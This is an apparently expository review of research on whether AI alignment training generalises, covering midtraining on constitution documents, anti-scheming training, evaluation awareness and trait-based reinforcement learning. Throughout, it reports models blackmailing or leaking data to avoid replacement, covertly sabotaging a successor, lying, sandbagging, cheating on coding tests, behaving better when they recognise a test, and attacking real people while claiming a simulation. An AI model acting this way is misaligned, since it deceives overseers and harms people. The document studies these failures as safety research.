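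Anthropic made the training data, the test and the audit. Claude wrote the advice conversations and rewrote the answers to match Anthropic's constitution, and the audit may well favour behaviour that the constitution describes. This makes the audit a less independent check than an outside group's would be, though it is not a flaw if the constitution describes good behaviour. The researchers used an older version of the audit for the main comparison, and they acknowledge that their auditing cannot rule out situations in which even Opus 4.5 would choose to take catastrophic action. Other developers may get different results with other base models and training methods.

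De la Fuente and Conmy provide a partial outside check, since they found that stated reasons also helped in different models and with different behaviours. But their models were small, and they did not compare test-like data with advice data. They also found a drawback that the Claude experiments didn't test for. Having a stronger model rewrite the training answers strengthened the trained behaviour but made the small model less accurate on a set of hard science questions. The small model lost less accuracy when it rewrote the answers itself.

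Anthropic's later assessment is less optimistic than the advice result might suggest. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, made understanding how training generalises one of its research directions. The update also mentions misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

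This does not contradict the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found one dataset whose effects reached well beyond its subject after trying others that worked less well or only on the test. On their evidence, developers cannot reliably predict which datasets will have such broad effects. For example, the filtered test-like transcripts and the unrewritten advice both showed good behaviour, but training on them had little effect even on the test.

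## Teaching principles through documents before fine-tuning

A set of good examples usually fits more than one rule. A model that trains on stories in which an office AI declines to blackmail someone may learn to respect people's privacy, or it may learn only to refuse in stories of that kind. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, and more examples of the same kind do not resolve it.

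*Midtraining* is meant to resolve it in advance. Developers take a pretrained model and train it further on documents, such as memos, news articles and stories, that describe how an AI should behave and why. Other language models usually write these documents. The developers then fine-tune the model on conversations. They hope that a model that has learned the reasons for a behaviour will need only a few demonstrations of it, and will extend it to cases the demonstrations don't cover.

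### Claude's constitution and stories about good AIs

Besides testing the advice dataset, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They then fine-tuned it on a small, general set of chats, which taught it the chat format but no particular behaviour. On the agentic misalignment test, a large set of both kinds of document cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 1% reached with the advice dataset is not comparable, because it averages three scenarios and comes from a model that had already had safety training.

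Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations with users, and none were about blackmail. The narration gave the AI's reasons and showed it setting boundaries or staying calm. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the stories' emphasis on good mental health matters, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work.

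The document format did matter. Models trained on the same content rewritten as chats, in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant answers, knew the constitution less well. The proposed explanation is that a model learns facts from documents throughout pretraining, so it readily accepts new ones in that form. A chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may instead teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

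The gains also lasted through reinforcement learning on a small Claude model, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that the models had learned facts about a character without fully taking the character to be themselves.

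### The same examples with different documents

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed most clearly how documents can change what a model learns from fine-tuning examples. They wrote two *model specs*, which are a developer's written descriptions of how its model should behave. Both specs listed the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by the value of affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. The researchers trained one small Llama model on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on identical chats about cheese.

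The two models generalized differently from the chats. The first preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed the values less strongly.

Li and colleagues then used the method on the agentic misalignment test, in which the agent could leak data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. Their spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning example was a single question and answer, with no tools or long tasks. The table shows how often two open models misbehaved (%).

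| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68 | 54 |
| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then examples | 5 | 7 |

This is substantial transfer from simple chats to agent tasks, far more than the documents or the examples produced alone. The advantage of adding documents depended on how much fine-tuning data there was. With documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many examples to do equally well. But on Qwen3, fine-tuning without documents did as well given enough examples with reasoning, and both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (McDougall, Conmy and Nanda, 2026) found that chat fine-tuning robustly instilled the desired traits in a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, even in unfamiliar situations. Documents may therefore matter most when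 good demonstrations are scarce.

Li and colleagues also tested whether explaining rules works better than only stating them. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, as long as the second, split them into many subrules. Both longer specs worked better than the short one. The explanations were better than the subrules at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. On Qwen2.5 this happened 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

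### Tests further from the documents

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reported that training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs improved its behaviour and that the effect survived later training. Using the documents only in the last 10% of the base model's training gave most of the benefit. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat this with a model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025.

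The researchers made three versions of the model. The first was trained on 230,000 of the same team's documents, about 340 million tokens, in which an AI faces a choice and takes the good option. The second was trained on the same amount of text about AIs that take the bad option, and the third on neither. All three then went through the same reasoning training on mathematics, coding and question answering, without any safety training that might have hidden the effect of the documents.

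On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the good-AI version scored highest and the bad-AI version lowest, as expected. On chat tests of deception, harmful advice and similar failures, the two versions trained on documents mostly performed alike, and both did at least as well as the third. On agent tasks, such as coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the three averages did not differ significantly. The gain shrank as the tests became less like the documents, just as gains from augmentation shrank on images unlike the altered ones.

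Training on documents about bad AIs sometimes left the model better behaved than training on documents about good ones. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make misbehaviour more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training. It also warns that the documents might only have made the model more aware of being tested.

These results contradict Anthropic's less than they seem to. Blackmail was one of the few tests on which the good-AI version beat the bad-AI version. The documents described fictional choices rather than explaining a spec, and they were not followed by demonstrations of good behaviour, which Li and colleagues had found necessary for the full effect. The experiment is strong evidence that stories about good AIs do not by themselves make a reasoning model behave well as an agent, but it is weaker evidence about documents followed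 by matching demonstrations.

### Ships, a charter and 164 examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when the demonstrations are imperfect. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews, so that the model could not have learned the answer in pretraining. The clerk may be motivated either to choose the cheapest crew or to follow a charter that never mentions cost. Under the charter, a crew must have enough skill, the right specialty and fewer than three runs that week. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, with a series of tie-breaks.

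One group of models read documents about clerks who follow the charter, another read about clerks who maximise profit, and a control group read unrelated text. After general training in following instructions, every model trained on 8,192 example assignments. In the basic version, all of these were *ambiguous*, because both motives led to the same crew and a model could learn either one. In one example, a run has difficulty 4, and Kest is the only crew with enough skill and also has the lowest quote, 405 coins.

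The researchers then tested the models on assignments where the charter and the cheapest price pointed to different crews. They also tried replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured one motive. The table gives the percentage of test assignments in which their largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, chose the charter's crew.

| Documents read first | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
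|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 | 13 | 92 |
| Unrelated text | 37 | 5 | 77 |
| Profit | 5 | 0 | 38 |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents determined the outcome, as in the cheese experiment. But 164 contrary examples undid the effect of 190 million tokens about the charter. Increasing the documents to 1 billion tokens only moved the figure from 13% to 17%. The two smaller models that responded to the documents showed the same reversal.

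The 164 examples were 2% of the total, but they were the only ones that indicated which motive was right, because the other 98% fit both motives equally well. The control row shows how strongly such examples affect any model. The result is still a warning for developers, because large fine-tuning sets contain mistakes, and a few consistent mistakes could have more effect than a great many documents.

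The 2% of profit examples also made the charter model sensitive to price. On average, the charter's crew cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest. As the researchers raised this premium, a charter model trained only on ambiguous examples kept choosing the charter's crew, but one trained with the profit examples quickly stopped choosing it.

Interviewing the models would not have revealed any of this. The two charter models, with and without the 164 examples, recalled the charter's clauses about equally well, recited them when asked how they would pick a crew, and were equally likely to put a fairness policy above a cheaper supplier in other settings. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found a similar gap between chat tests and agent tasks.

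### Rules that no example demonstrates

The main promise of midtraining is that models will follow principles in cases the fine-tuning data leaves out. To test this, Baines and colleagues made all the fine-tuning examples follow the charter, but only five of its seven clauses ever decided the choice. The documents also included the other two clauses, the weekly limit and one of the tie-breaks.

All the models, including the controls that had never read about the charter, learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly. On assignments that depended on the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 19% for its control. Gemma 3 27B chose correctly 37% of the time, compared with 26% for its control. Reading the documents improved the models' choices, but not enough for a developer to rely on.

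Some of that help came from demonstrations inside the documents. About half of the documents worked through a concrete case, and the rest only described the practice. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing clauses with the same amount of description, the gain shrank in both models. In a separate experiment with the smaller Gemma 3 12B and ambiguous examples, they removed the worked cases for every clause. The model then chose the charter's crew 37% of the time, compared with 65% after the usual documents and 22% for the control. Developers want midtraining to cover behaviour they cannot demonstrate, and description alone achieved much less here.

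The charter may be a hard test of this idea because it is a checklist. A model couldn't work out which tie-break to use from a general principle of fairness, so it had to remember the missing clauses. A constitution's values, by contrast, might help a model work out what to do in a new situation, as Li and colleagues' comparison of explanations with bare rules suggests.

A second invented setting gave an even worse result. The researchers wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language in which every line ends in two semicolons, and fine-tuned models on solutions that used four of its rules. They then tested the models on questions that each required one particular rule. GLM-4.5-Air's use of the four demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91% over the largest round of fine-tuning, while its use of four others, which appeared only in the documents, fell from 75% to 50%. In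 a 12-billion-parameter model, use of the undemonstrated rules fell from 48% to 9%. The fine-tuning solutions never used those rules, so fine-tuning may have taught the models not to use them.

### Reinforcement learning instead of examples

Baines and colleagues also replaced the supervised examples with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for choosing the right crew. To start with a model that could already reason, they added the changes from midtraining to the finished public version of a Gemma 4 model. After supervised training on ambiguous examples, the charter version picked the charter's crew 40% of the time and the control 20%. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task, without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both versions mostly chose the cheapest crew.

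When the model could reason before answering, the charter documents gave it a moderate advantage at the start, which shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. In its reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

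The researchers acknowledge that most of their results come from a single training run per condition, on three model families, and that the shipping task is far simpler than the situations alignment training is meant for. They based their methods on what developers have published, and they expect leading companies to have better ones. They conclude that public evidence does not yet show that midtraining can solve the central difficulties of aligning powerful AI.

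### Repeating the earlier experiments

The same team repeated the cheese experiment on six models, as closely as the published materials allowed. Documents about American values can make a model more pro-American by themselves, so they looked for something more specific, a change in what the model learns from the cheese chats. Let T be the strength of the value, D the documents and F the cheese fine-tuning. The quantity they computed is

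T(D and F) − T(F only) − T(D only) + T(neither).

Suppose a model shows the value in 30% of its answers after training on neither the documents nor the chats, 40% after the chats alone and 50% after the documents alone. If the two effects were separate, training on both would give 60%, so only a higher score would show that the documents had changed what the model learned from the chats. Across six models and two values, the excess over the sum of the separate effects was clearly positive in six of twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The Llama model showed the strongest effect for American values and none for affordability. The documents seem to influence what some models learn from the chats, but the effect is unpredictable.

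Midtraining worked better in their repeat of the agentic misalignment experiment. Qwen2.5 misbehaved 6% of the time after training on the documents and good examples. When they replaced 2% of the examples with ones that broke the spec, this rose to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. It took 20% bad examples to bring the model back to its untreated rate of 67%, and Qwen3 withstood an even larger share. One likely reason for the difference from the shipping task is that the remaining examples here supported the spec, whereas the shipping examples were neutral.

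Training on documents first also slows the damage from later training unrelated to the spec. De la Fuente and Conmy took two of Li and colleagues' published Qwen3 models, one with midtraining and one with fine-tuning only, and trained both further on harmless, general examples. At the worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement on the misalignment test, compared with 39% for the model with midtraining. Each result comes from a single run.

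Later training can also reward what the spec forbids. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a 20-billion-parameter open model a short constitution through documents, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then rewarded it for breaking the rules. It learned to break them, and its reasoning often argued that a rule did not cover the case. Unlike Li and colleagues, they found little difference between constitutions with and without reasons, although the only substantive reason they tested was America's national interest. Some effects of the character training lasted outside the rewarded behaviour. After learning to cheat on coding tasks, the model still cheated on short writing tasks about half as often as an untreated model.

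O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents for the opposite purpose, to stop a behaviour from spreading. Their documents described AIs that misbehave only when a special marker is present. They then fine-tuned a model on harmful advice with the marker in its instructions, and tested it without the marker. In a 120-billion-parameter model, broad misbehaviour fell from 41% to 17%, and documents about other kinds of bad behaviour also protected against the advice data. But the method did not work reliably in a smaller and a larger model of the same family, and instructions that resembled the training ones could bring the misbehaviour back without the marker. Instructing the model to give harmful advice during that fine-tuning, with no documents, worked at least as well.

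## Safety training for agents tested on unfamiliar tasks

Midtraining gives a model reasons for good behaviour before it sees any demonstrations. A developer can also train the behaviour directly, then test whether it carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Two groups did this with OpenAI's models and found large gains on tests they had not trained for. Another group trained smaller agents to copy a careful teacher. The agents' carefulness carried over to new tasks much less well than their ability to do the tasks.

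### Training a model to reason from written rules

An AI is *scheming* if it covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a joint study with OpenAI that tried to train models not to scheme. The success of such training is hard to judge because a model that has stopped scheming can look the same as one that has become better at hiding it. Models at the time did not pursue hidden goals consistently over long periods, so the researchers measured *covert actions* instead, such as lying, secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

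They started from the finished versions of o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models from 2025, and used *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to recall written rules and apply them in its reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research sets out the steps in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*:

1. The researchers wrote a specification of up to a page. Its first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others cover what to do when goals conflict, and warn the model against arguing that a good end justifies breaking a rule.
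2. They gave the model a task together with the specification, and collected its reasoning and actions.
3. They kept only the examples in which the model acted openly and also used the specification in its reasoning.
4. They fine-tuned the model on these examples with the specification removed from the input, so that it had to learn the rules.
5. They continued with reinforcement learning on similar tasks and rewarded only the actions. Grading the reasoning might have taught the model to write whatever the grader liked.

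The training tasks were narrow. In each one, the model could finish the job only by secretly breaking a rule, and the right response was to refuse and report the problem. Because a model could have earned full marks by refusing everything, the researchers added nearly identical tasks that could be completed honestly.

They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, which contained more than 180 environments, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. The evaluations covered sabotage, cheating on scored tasks, deliberate underperformance and misreporting facts, in settings that included software projects, companies and strategic games. One set recreated real cases in which a model had been deceptive.

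Covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction. Few improvements in image classification are this large. For example, Rusak and colleagues' noise training removed less than a tenth of the errors on corruptions other than noise.

The counts are conservative. A model can break a rule because it is confused, so about six people spent several days reading the reasoning in every flagged case and counted only those where the model plainly intended to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser standard would roughly double the rates.

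### The failures that remained

After training, covert actions persisted in some environments but not in others, and Hobbhahn said the reason was not always clear. In some failures the model reasoned as if the specification did not exist, and in others it cited the rule against lying and then lied. In a very few cases it misquoted a rule, or made one up, so that the specification seemed to require a lie. Hobbhahn thinks some of this resembles motivated reasoning in people, in that a model trained heavily to finish tasks looks for an argument that this case is an exception.

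The researchers also tested whether anti-scheming training could override a bad goal the model already had. They trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, which they called "GPT-5" for realism. The model then took more covert actions in general, even on unfamiliar tasks that did not involve the successor. Anti-scheming training largely suppressed the goal. In some runs, the model still sabotaged GPT-5 but announced it beforehand and emailed people about it afterwards, so it had learned to be open about the sabotage without giving up the goal. The researchers still found secret sabotage when they searched more. They had not tried to make the model resist the anti-scheming training, as a capable schemer might.

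Later training slightly weakened the effect. o4-mini's rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8% after reinforcement learning on coding and similar tasks, which used more than 100 times as much computing power as the anti-scheming training. The share of its reasoning that cited the specification fell from 81.5% to 65.8%, and it began to treat the rules more like suggestions.

### Recognising the test

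A model could pass all 26 evaluations by learning to recognise tests of honesty and behave well in them, without becoming more honest in real use. For example, in one evaluation, researchers asked o3 to grade a transcript of itself underperforming on purpose, and told it that it wouldn't be released if the underperformance was discovered. Sometimes o3 graded the transcript honestly only because it guessed it was being tested. In rare cases, it believed the claim that nobody could check its reasoning, and lied.

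To see whether evaluation awareness explained the results, the researchers first counted how often a model's reasoning clearly stated that it was in a test. This rose from 2.3% to 4.5% of samples for o3 during anti-scheming training, and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. They then edited o3's reasoning to find out whether awareness changed what it did:

- They took reasoning that mentioned a test, removed the mention and let the model continue. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24%.
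- They took reasoning that did not mention a test, inserted a mention and let the model continue. Covert actions fell from 24% to 18%.

Awareness improves o3's behaviour in these tests, but stated awareness can explain only part of the gain. Even if every sample in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have ended in a covert action, the rate after training would have been 0.4 + 4.5 = 4.9%, still far below the 13% before training. This calculation leaves out unstated awareness, which could be more common. Hobbhahn thinks awareness very probably accounts for some of the reduction but not all of it.

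Ordinary training can raise awareness much more. In an experimental OpenAI run with capabilities training but no safety training, the share of samples that mentioned a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about grading or oversight. OpenAI's version of the post reports that metagaming increased during capabilities training across alignment tests, capability tests and games. Hobbhahn's explanation is that knowing what a task rewards almost always helps a model score well.

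The problem has grown quickly in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) recognised Apollo's tests in 54% of cases on the strictest count and 80% on a looser one. Editing the reasoning, as the anti-scheming researchers did, would be harder with a model like this because it recognised most of the tests. The method also needs reasoning that people can read and trust. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on tests of models before release, that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

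A model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. In Anthropic's own audit of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model looked at readouts of the model's internal states and concluded that awareness of a test had affected a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

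An OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which used anonymised records of real coding sessions, found that models heeded warnings more often in real use than in a comparable test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and that their reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Success in the test depended on what the model guessed its purpose was. The model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately.

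A model can also excuse harm by reasoning that its situation is simulated. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model claims in its reasoning that the situation is simulated.

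A model that recognises a test may therefore score too high or too low, depending on what it thinks the test is for. The anti-scheming score is more likely to be too good than too bad, since the edits to o3's reasoning moved covert actions in that direction.

### Rewarding good traits in a small part of training

The anti-scheming researchers trained on one kind of covert action and tested on others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tried a broader target in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a paper from OpenAI. Earlier research had found that training a model on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. Jagadeesh and colleagues wanted to know whether good behaviour can spread the same way.

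They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, care about irreversible harm and applying fair standards to everyone. A language model then wrote conversations that tested each trait in twelve subject areas, such as health, law and engineering. In one, a user wants to update the software of 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for an important visitor. A good answer finds a way to avoid the update, or limits it to a few charging robots and prepares to reverse it. Each conversation came with criteria for good and bad answers, which determined the reward.

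The experiment compared two models that started from the same point and trained with the same computing power. In reinforcement learning, one trained only on OpenAI's standard mixture of tasks, while the other trained 95% on that mixture and 5% on the trait conversations. This is a better comparison than the before-and-after one in the anti-scheming study, because it separates the effect of the trait data from the effect of more training.

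On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The researchers then used 53 evaluations that other people or other OpenAI teams had built independently, covering deception, cheating on code, health advice and more. The trait model did better on 44 of them, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The evaluations included anti-scheming tests from the Apollo study and a test of deceptive tool use. Scores on the tool-use test improved although the trait data included no training for good behaviour with tools. By contrast, MacDiarmid and colleagues had found that safety training on chats left misbehaviour in agent tasks.

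Two further models tested transfer between subjects more directly. One trained on trait conversations that excluded health and science, and still improved on tests of health and mental health. The other trained only on health conversations and was tested on everything but health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, by 11.3 points on average, with 14 significant gains and one significant loss. These are some of its scores, where higher is better:

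| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in its reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about its values and aims | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The gain on general misalignment could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The gain on coding is striking because conversations about medicine don't involve passing software tests, but the health-only model still cheated often.

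### How much the controls rule out

To check whether the conversations themselves had caused the improvement, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait model did on seven. The improvement therefore came from the reward and not just from seeing difficult ethical situations.

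A model can also look safer by refusing more. The trait model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday chats, compared with 1.5%. But on the cases that neither model refused, the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The researchers' evidence on evaluation awareness is less reassuring than they suggest. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use material from real use, which a model is less likely to take for a test. The trait model did better on 14 of these, but its average gain across all 16 was only 3.6 points. Since the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 points, the gain on the other 37 must have averaged about 11.5, roughly three times as large. Real requests may simply offer fewer chances to misbehave and so leave less room for improvement. The same gap would also appear if the model behaved best where it suspected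 a test. The researchers accept that awareness may have contributed.

Another possible explanation is a general improvement in ability, which the study does not treat as a problem. The trait model scored 4.7 points higher than the baseline on a set of graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering benchmark, which the study presents as evidence that the training did no damage. But some of the gain on alignment tests, particularly those about facts and health, may come from a more capable model. The study does not estimate what a normal model of the same ability would score, so in the terms that Taori and colleagues used for images, it shows positive relative robustness but provides little evidence about effective robustness.

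Before the training experiments, the team had compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment evaluations. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, which is more than chance would produce, but a model's rank on one evaluation was still almost no guide to its rank on another. The weakest version of the assumption therefore nearly fails while the strict version does well, the reverse of the usual order. The two results are compatible because released models differ in many ways at once, whereas the experiment changed one thing that raises scores on many evaluations. Taori and colleagues' image results showed the opposite pattern, with a high correlation and an intervention that failed.

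The trait training also helped when someone tried to push the model towards bad behaviour. An instruction to give inaccurate and careless medical advice lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models responded about equally to an instruction to give careful advice, so the trait model had not become harder to direct in general. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trait model's score on questions about its values fell by 0.07, while a comparison model's fell by 0.46. However, the comparison model had not gone through the reinforcement learning, so standard training might have given the same protection.

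It is hard to say how unfamiliar the 53 evaluations were. A test of deception in reasoning and a test of cheating on code look nothing like a conversation about turmeric and Crohn's disease, but honesty helps with all three. Jagadeesh and colleagues regard this overlap as part of their hypothesis that alignment may depend on a small number of broad tendencies, so that training a few of them improves results on many tests.

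### Why a safe solution may be harder to generalise

In earlier work, agents often learned to do new tasks but failed to do them safely, even when they were safe on the training tasks. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that better training methods may not fully solve this problem, because the link from a task to its safe execution can be more complicated than the link from a task to its execution.

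In a hypothetical example, a drone has to fly to targets 20 metres away. If one target is a metre to the left of another, the straight-line headings differ by about 3 degrees, so a drone that has practised on one can easily guess the heading for the other. If a no-fly zone is in the way, the shortest safe routes to the two targets may pass it on opposite sides, with headings 60 degrees apart, and practice on one target is then little help in guessing the heading for the other.

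The *Lipschitz constant* measures this kind of sensitivity. For a rule K that gives the right behaviour K(Q) for each task Q, it is the largest value of

‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

over all pairs of different tasks, or in words, the most that the right behaviour can change for a given change in the task. Earlier theory links a larger constant to greater difficulty in learning the rule from examples.

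Slutzky and colleagues study the constant in a standard problem from control theory. A system has a state x, such as the position and speed of a machine, which changes at each step according to

xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ + D·wₜ,

where u is the agent's action, w is a disturbance, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. At each step the agent loses xᵀQx + uᵀRu, so it wants to keep the state near zero without acting too strongly. The matrix Q sets how much each kind of deviation costs, and it is the task. R stays fixed.

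In this problem the best action is always a matrix times the current state, u = K(Q)·x. The matrix K_unsafe(Q) minimises average loss under random disturbances, while K_safe(Q) minimises loss under the worst possible disturbances of a limited total size, which engineers call H-infinity robustness. The agent learns the right matrix perfectly for the training tasks and has to infer it for the rest, so any failure on new tasks is a failure to generalise.

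### The theorem and its conditions

Write a for the size (spectral norm) of A, and b for ‖B‖²·‖R⁻¹‖, which is larger when actions are powerful and cheap. The theorem states that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ [ α³ / ( a·(2 + 4b) ) ] · Lip(K_unsafe),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how nearly A, B and R⁻¹ are all at their largest in the same direction. It relies on three assumptions:

- **Stability margin.** The system must settle quickly without any control. Simplified, the condition is a < 1 / (1 + √2·(1 + b)). With b = 1, a has to be below about 0.26, so the state shrinks by roughly three quarters at each step.
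- **Symmetry.** A, B and D are symmetric and commute with one another and with R, which makes it possible to split the problem into separate one-dimensional ones.
- **Regularity.** In at least one of the directions that determine α, neither A nor D is zero.

The proof gives an upper bound on the ordinary controller's sensitivity and a lower bound on the safe controller's. The upper bound is 2a·‖B‖·‖R⁻¹‖·(1 + 2b). It shrinks as a shrinks, because the ordinary controller needs to do little in a system that settles by itself, whatever the task.

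With b = 1 and α = 1, the factor in square brackets is 1/(6a). For a = 0.02, the safe rule is at least 8 times as sensitive as the ordinary one. For a = 0.25, the factor is about 0.67, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe rule is more sensitive. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but when they estimated the two constants numerically for random four-dimensional systems, the safe rule's constant was consistently larger, even where the factor was below one or the assumptions did not hold.

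The theorem applies to a simple kind of system and to one kind of safety, withstanding disturbances. It does not cover avoiding forbidden situations, as in the drone example. It also compares sensitivities, and the link between sensitivity and failure on new tasks comes from other people's results.

### Copying a safe teacher

The experiments test that step. In each setting, one agent learned to copy a teacher that ignored safety, and another learned to copy a teacher that did the same tasks safely. Slutzky and colleagues measured how far each agent's actions were from its teacher's. They did not compare rewards, because safety requirements change how much reward is available.

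- **Linear system.** This is the control problem from the theorem, with ten dimensions and a limited number of examples for each training task.
- **Quadcopter.** A small neural network flies a simulated quadcopter to a target position. One safe teacher avoids randomly placed banned regions, and another withstands hostile pushes.
- **Customer records.** A language model with about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2, works in a simulated web browser on jobs such as creating an account. The teacher is GPT-5.2, with or without safety requirements in its instructions. Under the requirements, the teacher should, for example, notify the user before saving personal information and warn about an invalid email address.

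The table shows the average distance from the teacher. The units differ between settings, so only figures within a setting are comparable.

| Setting | Teacher | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Ordinary | 1.4 | 34 |
| Linear system | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Quadcopter | Ordinary | 0.3 | 25 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids banned regions | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, withstands pushes | 0.7 | 194 |
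| Customer records | Ordinary | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The agents copied safe and ordinary teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks the agents with safe teachers did much worse. For the language model, whose results are the most relevant to current AI agents, error on new tasks rose by about 1 point with the ordinary teacher and about 9.5 points with the safe one. A developer who checked only whether the agent could still do new tasks would have seen almost no problem.

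These numbers measure how far an agent's behaviour is from a safe teacher's, not how often it has accidents, so they are limited evidence about safety. An agent can differ from the teacher and still be safe, as when it words a warning differently, or it can differ only slightly and fly into a banned region. The quadcopter result also reflects poor generalisation overall, since even with the ordinary teacher, error was about 75 times higher on new targets than on the training targets.

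### Whether the results conflict

The studies use "unfamiliar" for quite different changes:

| Study | What differed in the test | What stayed the same | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and OpenAI | Kind of misconduct, setting | The rule against covert action | Share of samples with intended deception |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Subject, format, grader | Broad qualities such as honesty | Scores on 53 evaluations |
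| Slutzky and colleagues | The task itself | The environment and the safety requirements | Distance from the teacher's actions |

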